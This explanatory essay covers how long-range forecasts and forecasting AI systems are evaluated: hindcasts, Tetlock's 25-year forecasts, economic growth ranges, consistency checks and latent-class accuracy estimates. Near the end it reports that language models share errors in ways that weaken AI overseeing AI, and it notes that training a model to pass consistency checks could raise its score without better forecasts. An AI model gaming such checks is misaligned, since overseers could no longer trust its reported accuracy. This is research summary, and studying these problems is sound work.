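This is good evidence that the cutoffs had an effect, but surprise at a sentence is not a probability forecast. If a 100-byte description has a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte, the model had a 1 in 2^150 chance of producing exactly those words. The chance of the event itself is different, because people could describe it in many other ways.

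Wording can also raise the measured surprise of a text, even when the event it describes is not unexpected. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and tested them on matched sentences containing either words from that period or later ones. For the largest model, the later words were more surprising by about 3.1 bits per byte. A report of the first Moon landing might score as more surprising for Talkie partly because it contains the word "astronaut", even if Talkie was trained on plenty of stories about trips to the Moon. The comparison with Llama can't rule this out, because Llama was trained on text that included the new words as well as the news.

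Writing style can also lower a model's score. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models represent the past by having them choose between possible passages. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than random guessing. This happened because the answers were long enough for style to affect the choice, and the models assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic version.

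Testers could get closer to a forecast by comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as whether a parliament approved or rejected a treaty. They could also ask the model for a probability. Either way, they would need to check the model's calibration over many events. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of how forecasts get worse at longer horizons. The levelling off after the 1960s doesn't show that Talkie can forecast 2010 as well as 1970, since it may have no useful information about either year.

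### Only six separate quarter-centuries

Even for a strong model with no leaks, history provides few long periods to test on. The past 150 years contain fifteen separate decades but only six separate periods of 25 years. Suppose a forecaster answers one yes-or-no question about each of the six periods and gets three right. The standard error of a hit rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. The forecaster's true hit rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 88%, so the test can't distinguish someone who is nearly always wrong from someone who is usually right.

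With fifteen decades, the standard error is still 13 points. To reduce it to 5 points for 25-year forecasts, testers would need 100 separate periods, or 2,500 years of records.

Starting a new forecast every year doesn't solve the problem. The periods 1900–1925 and 1901–1926 have 24 years in common, so a forecaster who is right about one will usually be right about the other. Using many countries helps more, but their histories are not independent. Suppose testers use 50 countries, and the forecaster's successes in any two of them have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The 50 countries provide about as much information as three independent ones, because 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) is 3.2. Over six periods, the standard error would still be about 11 percentage points.

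Time-locked models are also limited because each cutoff supplies only one starting point. Testing all six periods from 1875 onwards would require models with cutoffs about 25 years apart, beginning in 1875. TimeCapsuleLLM has an 1875 cutoff, but in the test by Luo and colleagues it did not correctly identify and date a single event, even from before that year. Forecasts that people published decades ago can be tested without such models, but they come from the same few periods.

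### From 38 years of weather to two and a half

Weather forecasters have far better records than economists, but they also run short of test data once they exclude the years used for training. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, on forecasts up to about four weeks ahead. The test included 456 forecasts from 1981 to 2018, but most of that period overlapped with the models' training data, which covered 1979 to 2021 for GraphCast and 1979 to 2015 for FourCastNetV2. The independent period, from January 2022 to June 2024, contained only 60 forecasts.

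The broad results were similar in both tests. The AI models did well in the first week, but by the third and fourth weeks the average of several runs of a conventional physics-based model was better. The clearest difference between the tests was in predictions of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of wind and rain that travels east around the tropics and typically returns every 30 to 60 days. GraphCast predicted it much less well, relative to the other models, in the independent test.

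That drop suggests that the longer test made GraphCast look better than it was, but there are other explanations. The short period contained few of these events. The researchers also compared the AI models with a newer physics-based model than before. In the longer test, they could correct each model for its own average errors, but the short period was too brief for this. GraphCast has large errors in its tropical winds, so the missing correction may have lowered its accuracy more than that of the other models. Sixty forecasts are too few to show how much each explanation contributed.

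Some researchers add simulated weather to the scarce records. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used DLESyM, an AI model trained on real weather to predict a short time ahead. They ran it forward for 90 years from each of 200 starting dates. They discarded the runs that became unstable, about 14% of the total, which left roughly 15,000 years of simulated climate. The simulation took four hours on 96 graphics processors.

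They used the simulated years to train and test a second model that forecasts weeks or months ahead in a single step. In the simulated world, this second model beat a forecast based on the long-run average and was nearly as accurate as DLESyM itself. This shows that the second model learned how the simulation behaves, but the simulation differs from the real atmosphere. DLESyM tracks only eight atmospheric variables and one for the ocean, while leading AI weather models track roughly 100. Small disturbances also grow too slowly in DLESyM, which changes how predictable its weather is.

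Martin and colleagues therefore adjusted the second model with real data and tested it on real weather. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, it did about as well as the leading European forecasting system, and training on simulated years had improved it. Forecasters can repeat such a check every few weeks. A simulated century of economic history would have to include new technologies and political upheavals, and its builders would have to use the same six quarter-centuries to check whether it did so realistically.

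## How well can anyone forecast years or decades ahead?

A forecast written down decades ago avoids the main problem with hindcasts, because its author could not have known the outcome. Such forecasts are rare, though. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with optimists citing old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics citing ones that failed badly. A properly designed experiment would be better, but it would take at least ten years to produce a result.

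In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, thought nobody had shown any skill at forecasting politics or the economy a decade ahead, apart from stating the obvious and making the odd lucky guess. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, cites this view. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. But he had also collected a small set of much longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022.

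### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) grades forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

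There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers compared specialists in each topic with the other forecasters, who were highly educated but worked on other things, and compared both groups with two baselines. One baseline always forecast a 0% chance of change. The other always forecast the rate at which changes turned out to happen, which gave it an unfair advantage because nobody knew that rate at the time. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better).

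| Questions | Years ahead | Always 0% | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Borders** | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast better than the non-specialists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both beat the baselines, but the specialists had no advantage.

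The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. They account for five of the 42 questions, because the forecasters considered two of the countries in both years. The researchers' significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. This was impressive, but it relied on knowing about weapons programmes that already existed, whereas many of the things people want to forecast for 2050 have not started yet.

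Tetlock and colleagues say they chose outcomes that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

The researchers also extended the trend in the scores beyond 25 years. In this projection, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still beat that baseline after a century. But a curve fitted to only three horizons is weak evidence about longer ones, and always answering 50% is very easy to beat when events are rare. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 from always answering 0% on the 25-year nuclear questions.

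### Does a good short-term record vouch for long-term answers?

Long-range forecasts take a long time to grade, so one option is to grade the same people on nearer questions and trust the most accurate ones about the distant future. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

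The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

The result is a good reason to prefer either group to the public on questions about the next three years. It can't settle a disagreement between the two groups about the rest of the century, because neither has the better record. Even if one group had clearly done better over three years, it might not have been the better guide to the long run. As *Hurdles of using forecasting* points out, expecting things to change more slowly than people think is a good habit for short-term questions but may be a bad one over decades. Forecasters who pick up such habits from quick feedback may not know where their intuitions came from.

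Rare catastrophes make short-term records especially misleading. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% has about a two in three chance of a perfect record after 20 years. Until the catastrophe happens, this forecaster will score better than one who correctly says 2%.

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

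| Within | Proliferation specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **10 years** | 5% | 13% |
| **25 years** | 11% | 18% |
| **50 years** | 29% | 30% |
| **100 years** | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better at 10 and 25 years. But ten years without nuclear war had a 95% chance if the specialists were right and an 87% chance if the other view was right. The outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' view, which is almost no evidence for either view. A single nuclear war in those ten years would have given the specialists the worse score.

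The specialists and non-specialists gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead. Knowing who is more accurate helps only when forecasters disagree, so here it would barely change the forecast for 2097.

A track record has some value, since the nuclear specialists who made better 10-year forecasts also made better 25-year ones. But those forecasts were about the same countries and the same slow process, so the study gives much less reason to trust a good forecaster of next year's elections to predict the world in 2100.

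### Six years in the life of a family

A shortage of cases should be less of a problem when predicting what happens to families than to nuclear powers, because there are millions of families and only a few nuclear powers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested this, the Fragile Families Challenge.

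The contest used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, and later the children and their teachers, and had visited the homes to test the children and observe their surroundings. The data contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance);
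- whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced;
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers gave the teams the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families from the other half. This made the task easier than a real forecast, in which nobody's outcomes at 15 would be known yet. 160 teams entered, and many used machine learning.

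The organisers measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² measures the reduction in squared error, so the typical error falls by a smaller percentage. With an R² of 0.2, it falls by 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. If predicting the average grade for everyone were typically off by 0.70 grade points (an invented figure), the best model would be off by about 0.63. With an R² of 0.05, the typical error falls by only about 2.5%.

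The baseline was a simple regression with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. It did better than many of the entries and only slightly worse than the best, so the other 12,900 or so variables added very little.

One possible explanation is missing data. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy, and the teams had no record of what happened to the test families between the ages of 9 and 15. A parent's illness or a move to a better school during those years could have changed the outcomes at age 15.

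The results suggest that a better method would not have done much better on the same data. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them hardly helped. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so even a good program would struggle to separate real patterns from coincidences. A better method might have done better with many more families.

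The outcomes may also have been largely unpredictable at age nine. Every team made its largest errors on the same few families, typically those with unusual outcomes, such as an eviction. This would happen if evictions depended mostly on chance or on something the study didn't measure, and the contest results don't show which. Researchers could investigate by adding more families and new kinds of data separately. If either improved accuracy, they would know what had been missing, and if neither did, it would be more likely that the outcomes really were unpredictable.

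Salganik and colleagues claim only to have measured predictability in one setting. They advise governments to compare any complex model with a simple one before using it to make decisions about families.

### Economic growth over a lifetime

An economy's average income may be easier to predict than any one family's, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across millions of families. But a 50-year forecast depends on slow changes in growth, and economic records contain few such changes.

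*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a method for this problem. One series it uses is the growth of American GDP (total output) per person from 1947 to 2014, which has about 270 quarterly figures. Most of the movement from quarter to quarter is of little use for predicting the next half-century, so Müller and Watson fit 12 slow waves to the series and discard all faster movement. The slowest wave completes half a cycle in the 68 years, the next completes a full cycle, and the twelfth completes six.

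This leaves the average growth rate and 12 numbers that show how much growth has varied over long periods. Twelve numbers are a small sample, so the range of possible future growth has to be wide. In the simplest version, which assumes that growth varies around a fixed average, the range is

past average ± t × s × √(1/T + 1/h)

Here T is the number of years of data and h is the number of years to forecast. The long-run standard deviation, s, comes from the waves. The multiplier t depends on how confident the forecaster wants to be, and is about 1.01 for a 67% range with 12 waves. The 1/T term allows for uncertainty about the true average, and the 1/h term allows for luck in the years ahead.

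Müller and Watson apply this to a hypothetical forecast made in 1946 for the next 46 years. From 1901 to 1946, growth averaged 1.86% a year and s was 8.54, so the range is 1.86 ± 1.01 × 8.54 × √(2/46), or about 0.1% to 3.7%. Actual growth was 2.1%. The economy became much steadier after the war, and the post-war value of s (2.6) would have given a range of only 1.3% to 2.4%, but a forecaster in 1946 couldn't have known that s would fall. Because the method measures past uncertainty, it can't show whether the future will be equally uncertain.

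The full version also allows for slow growth to persist, so that a bad decade makes another more likely. Its 90% range for average growth per person, starting from 2014, is 0.3% to 3.7% a year over 10 years and 0.9% to 2.7% over 75 years. The growth range narrows over time because good and bad decades partly cancel, but the range of future incomes gets much wider because growth compounds. After 80 years, an income of $50,000 becomes about $102,000 at 0.9% a year and $421,000 at 2.7%.

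Müller and Watson also give a more cautious range, designed to be wide enough however persistent slow growth turns out to be. For 75 years, it runs from −0.9% to 3.2% a year. After 80 years at those rates, the same income would be $24,000 at the low end or $621,000 at the high end. A pension planner could use such a forecast for little more than ruling out plans that work only if growth is near the middle of the range.

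Lunsford and West (2024) tested ranges of this kind in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They used 136 series, each covering about 150 years, for variables such as growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. For each series, they made a forecast from the first 48 years of data, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They counted how often the actual average fell inside the forecast's 68% range, which should happen 68% of the time if the range is accurate.

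For growth and other variables that tend to return to an average, the full version of Müller and Watson's method came close to good calibration over the shorter periods. In the median series, its ranges contained the outcome 73% of the time over 10 years and 67% over 25 years. Over 50 years, the median fell to 58%, with a quarter of the series below 32% and another quarter above 81%. A much simpler model, in which each year's value depends partly on the previous year's, did about as well at 10 and 25 years. None of the six models that Lunsford and West tested was well calibrated at 50 years.

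The 50-year result could be partly bad luck, because each series contains at most two 50-year forecast periods that don't overlap. Data from other countries help a little. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) gets narrower ranges by analysing many countries together, but its forecasts for the next 100 years are still very uncertain.

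Experts can consider causes that have no precedent in the data. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus surveyed experts about long-run growth in 2018 and also used Müller and Watson's method. But according to Lunsford and West, the three researchers did not test how reliable the resulting uncertainty estimates were.

A more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), asked experts how AI might affect the American economy. Their median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI progresses rapidly, with systems surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. These forecasts therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have been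 bad at predicting.

### When AI moves faster than the forecasts

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the 2022 tournament. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

A single miss should change how much weight the forecasters' predictions get, though it does not show that they were badly calibrated. Suppose another forecaster had said 40%, and a reader initially thought the 5% figure was four times as likely to be right. The proof was eight times as likely if the right figure was 40% than if it was 5%, so the reader should now consider 40% twice as likely to be right as 5%.

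This reasoning is fair only if the question was not picked because of its answer. Surprising successes get far more attention than the many things AI failed to do on time. Alexander points to a long list of failed AI forecasts, but that list can't show how often forecasters were right. The tournament is better evidence because its participants answered a common set of questions before anyone knew the outcomes. Even so, the tournament's errors about AI are probably not independent, since faster progress than expected would make many forecasts too low at once.

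Forecasters usually start from past frequencies, which may be one reason their forecasts go wrong. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, a rate of about 4% a year. Adding a little for AI would have given an estimate of about 5%. That estimate is sensible as long as problems keep getting solved in the same way, but it fails when a new kind of solver appears.

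*Hurdles of using forecasting* points out that a forecaster can weigh evidence correctly and still go wrong if the true explanation is not among the possibilities considered. The essay suggests that this is common with AI, citing how few observers foresaw the rise of large language models. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

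If forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, replacing humans with AI systems has not solved the problem, since the AI forecasters made the same mistake about the Millennium Problems. Correcting for this tendency is also risky. Someone who raises every forecast of AI progress because past ones were too low will do badly if progress slows, and past misses don't show when that might happen. It will take years to learn whether AI systems are any better at long horizons. ForecastBench's first ten-year forecasts were made in 2024 and can't be checked until 2034.

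## What can be checked when there is no answer to compare with?

When a forecast won't come due for years, or a question will never be settled, testers can still compare a system's answers with one another or with those of other systems. These comparisons can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the truth, but they are much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

### Rules that correct answers must obey

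A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers obey a rule that any correct set of answers must obey. For example, Argentina's chance of winning a football World Cup can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. If a forecaster gives a higher chance of winning, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Its strength is obvious from the games it wins, but nobody can say whether its score for a single position is right. The scores run from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). The researchers looked for pairs of positions that should have the same score:

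- **Mirrored positions:** if White and Black swap their pieces and their turn, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Rotated boards:** without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves:** making the move that Leela considers best should barely change its score.

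| Rule | Positions tested | Scores differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirrored positions** | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| **Rotated boards** | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| **Forced moves** | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| **Recommended moves** | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance from a draw to a win. Contradictions this large were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black made the move Leela recommended, its estimate dropped to 0%, because the move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

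Leela fails these checks and still beats every human player, so a failed check shows that a particular answer is wrong, not that the system is bad at its task. The failure rate also depends on how hard testers look for failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when a program searched for rotated boards with the largest contradictions as when they picked boards at random. A low failure rate on random cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

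### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also asked the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts about years as late as 2050, and checked the forecasts against four rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that rewording a question must not change the answer. A third applies to quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by 2032 can't be lower than the number by 2028.

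The fourth rule is Bayes' rule. For two events A and B, the chance of A given B times the chance of B must equal the chance of B given A times the chance of A, because each product is the chance that both happen.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Event and opposite** | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| **Rewording** | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| **One direction only** | 42.0% | 16.0% |
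| **Bayes' rule** | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because the researchers measured it differently. They counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points as a strong violation of the first two rules. For Bayes' rule they took the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points was enough. Some inconsistency also comes from randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

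Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut its strong violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%. Its violations in the rewording test rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five questions out of 104 and could be chance, but there was no sign that prompting the model to follow one rule made it more consistent in general.

Bail decisions are hard to check because if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime on bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect had a worse record. These inconsistencies show an error even though the right decision is unknown.

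### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

If a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 101%, that is a smaller violation than if they add up to 150%. Testers also need a way to compare violations of different rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures them all by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

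Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. With these chances as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 50 cents. A trader can sell one of each to the forecaster for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader makes 10 cents whatever happens.

If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited profit from even the smallest inconsistency. The researchers therefore assume that each bet moves the price. A trader who moves a probability from *old* to *new* receives ln(new/old) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss.

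In the example, the trader does best by moving the event to 55.05% and its opposite to 44.95%, which add up to 100%. The profit is then

- if the event happens: ln(0.5505/0.60) + ln(0.5505/0.50) = −0.086 + 0.096 = 0.010
- if it doesn't: ln(0.4495/0.40) + ln(0.4495/0.50) = 0.117 − 0.107 = 0.010

With any other pair of prices, the trader would earn less in at least one of the two cases, so about 1 cent is the most the trader can guarantee. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if its score is at least 0.01.

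The same gap gets a higher score when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives an event 89% and its opposite 1% is also off by 10 points, but the score is 0.057. The higher score is reasonable because 1% for the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while 89% implies only about 8 to 1.

Paleka and colleagues applied the score to ten rules and tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the rule about an event and its opposite 58% of the time. It failed a rule about two events both happening 24% of the time, but that rule is easier to satisfy. For example, if the events have chances of 60% and 70%, the chance of both can be anything from 30% to 60%.

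### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The answers to the questions in these tests became known in the summer of 2024, so the researchers could calculate each forecaster's Brier score. The table shows how closely the Brier scores tracked the inconsistency scores, which were calculated without knowing the outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose together in a perfect straight line.

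| Correlated with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Event and opposite** | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| **Conditional probability** | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| **All ten rules together** | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| **Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test** | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is a baseline, since MMLU has nothing to do with forecasting. Yet a model's errors on MMLU were nearly as good a guide to its Brier score as its total inconsistency score based on betting profit. Much of the link between inconsistency and Brier score could exist because better models do better at most things. A second inconsistency score, based on standard deviations instead of profit, was a clearly better guide than MMLU when the researchers combined all ten rules (0.85 and 0.66).

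The most promising result is for the conditional rule, which requires, for example, that the chance of a recession multiplied by the chance of high unemployment given a recession equal the chance of both. This rule did well on both sets of questions and with both scores, which makes it less likely that it stood out among the ten rules by luck. However, the comparison used only a few forecasters, and some were the same model with different instructions.

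The link may also not hold for forecasts years ahead, since these questions all came due within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on 900 questions about 2028. Testers can run the checks today and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if the two tend to go together. The researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's final prices, so that 60% and 50% would become about 55% and 45%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. Developers who train a model to pass consistency checks could therefore raise its score without improving its forecasts.

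### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules. The answers for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rewording a question doesn't change the answer, and no event gets a lower probability than another event that would guarantee it. The forecaster fails the other three rules. One is the conditional rule, under which the probability of both events happening should be 50% of 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%.

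A program can also pass all ten without knowing anything about the world. Suppose it simulates 100 futures for an economy. A recession occurs in 30 of them, high unemployment in 20, and both in 15. The program would forecast a 30% chance of recession, a 35% chance of at least one of the two, and a 50% chance of high unemployment given a recession. These numbers satisfy every rule because they all come from counting the same futures. They would still do so if the simulation were badly wrong and the real chance of a recession were 3%.

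Probabilities counted from one set of Delphi-2M's sampled disease histories would also be consistent with each other even if the researchers had trained the model on scrambled records.

A failed consistency check puts a lower limit on the error. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance of the event is 55%, they add up to exactly 10. If it is 5%, the forecasts are off by 55 and 45 points, for a total of 100, but the inconsistency is still only 10 points. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how far the error exceeds that minimum.

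Fluri and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that some forecasts change the outcome. Several forecasts might each come true if published, so there may be no single correct answer for the rules to apply to.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Doctors have long needed ways to judge tests without a perfect reference. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* applies one such method to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. It explains that the definitive test for a disease may be invasive, risky or expensive. Doctors can't ethically perform a risky procedure on thousands of apparently healthy people just to measure a blood test's accuracy.

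The usual alternative is to give several imperfect tests to the same people and estimate each test's accuracy from how often they agree. Statisticians call this *latent-class analysis*, because each person belongs to a class (sick or healthy) that nobody observes directly. Dawid and Skene published a version for human observers in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for diagnostic tests in 1980.

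A simple case shows how it works. Three judges, A, B and C, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

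2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 is A's edge over guessing, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products of edges are then

- A × B = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- A × C = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- B × C = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels B and C, so the square of A's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's edge is 0.8, which is an accuracy of 0.9. B's edge is then 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Their accuracies are therefore 0.8 and 0.7, calculated, like A's, without knowing the correct answer to any question.

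The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with one another exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so anyone using the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Real tests rarely produce false positives and false negatives at the same rate. Dawid and Skene's model gives each judge a separate error rate for each true answer. A program starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

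Hui and Walter's original design needs only two tests, used on two groups of people in which the disease is not equally common. Each group has four possible pairs of results. Their shares add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent figures, for six in total. There are also six unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the frequency of the disease in each group. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition, by which three tests are enough for a single group.

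### When the judges share an error

All of these calculations assume that, for any given true answer, the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases something misleads all three judges into giving the same wrong answer. In the other 90%, they judge independently and as accurately as before. A's true accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

The shared errors make the judges agree more often. A and B agree in all of the misleading cases and in 74% of the others, so they agree in 76.6% of cases overall. The other two pairs agree in 69.4% and 65.8%. The products of the edges are therefore 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316, and the same calculation gives A an edge of √(0.532 × 0.388 / 0.316), or 0.81.

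| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| **B** | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| **C** | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All three judges got worse, yet none of the estimates fell, and those for B and C rose. Working out three accuracies uses all three agreement rates, so none is left over to reveal the problem. A fourth judge would help somewhat, because four judges give six agreement rates. If the estimate of A's accuracy depended on which two other judges were used in the calculation, testers would know that an assumption had failed. But if all four judges were equally accurate, every pair would agree equally often, and testers could not detect the shared errors from these rates.

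Medical researchers sometimes have good reason to expect two tests to make the same errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* describes four tests for an intestinal disease of sheep and goats. Two of them measured the same biological process, so if one was wrong about an animal, the other probably would be too. The researchers added terms to their model to allow for this. Such terms are extra unknowns, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that estimates from latent-class models always depend to some extent on the model researchers choose.

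### How often language models make the same mistakes

People often ask several language models the same question and trust the answer more if the models agree. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions with more options, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

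More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Part of this pattern may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

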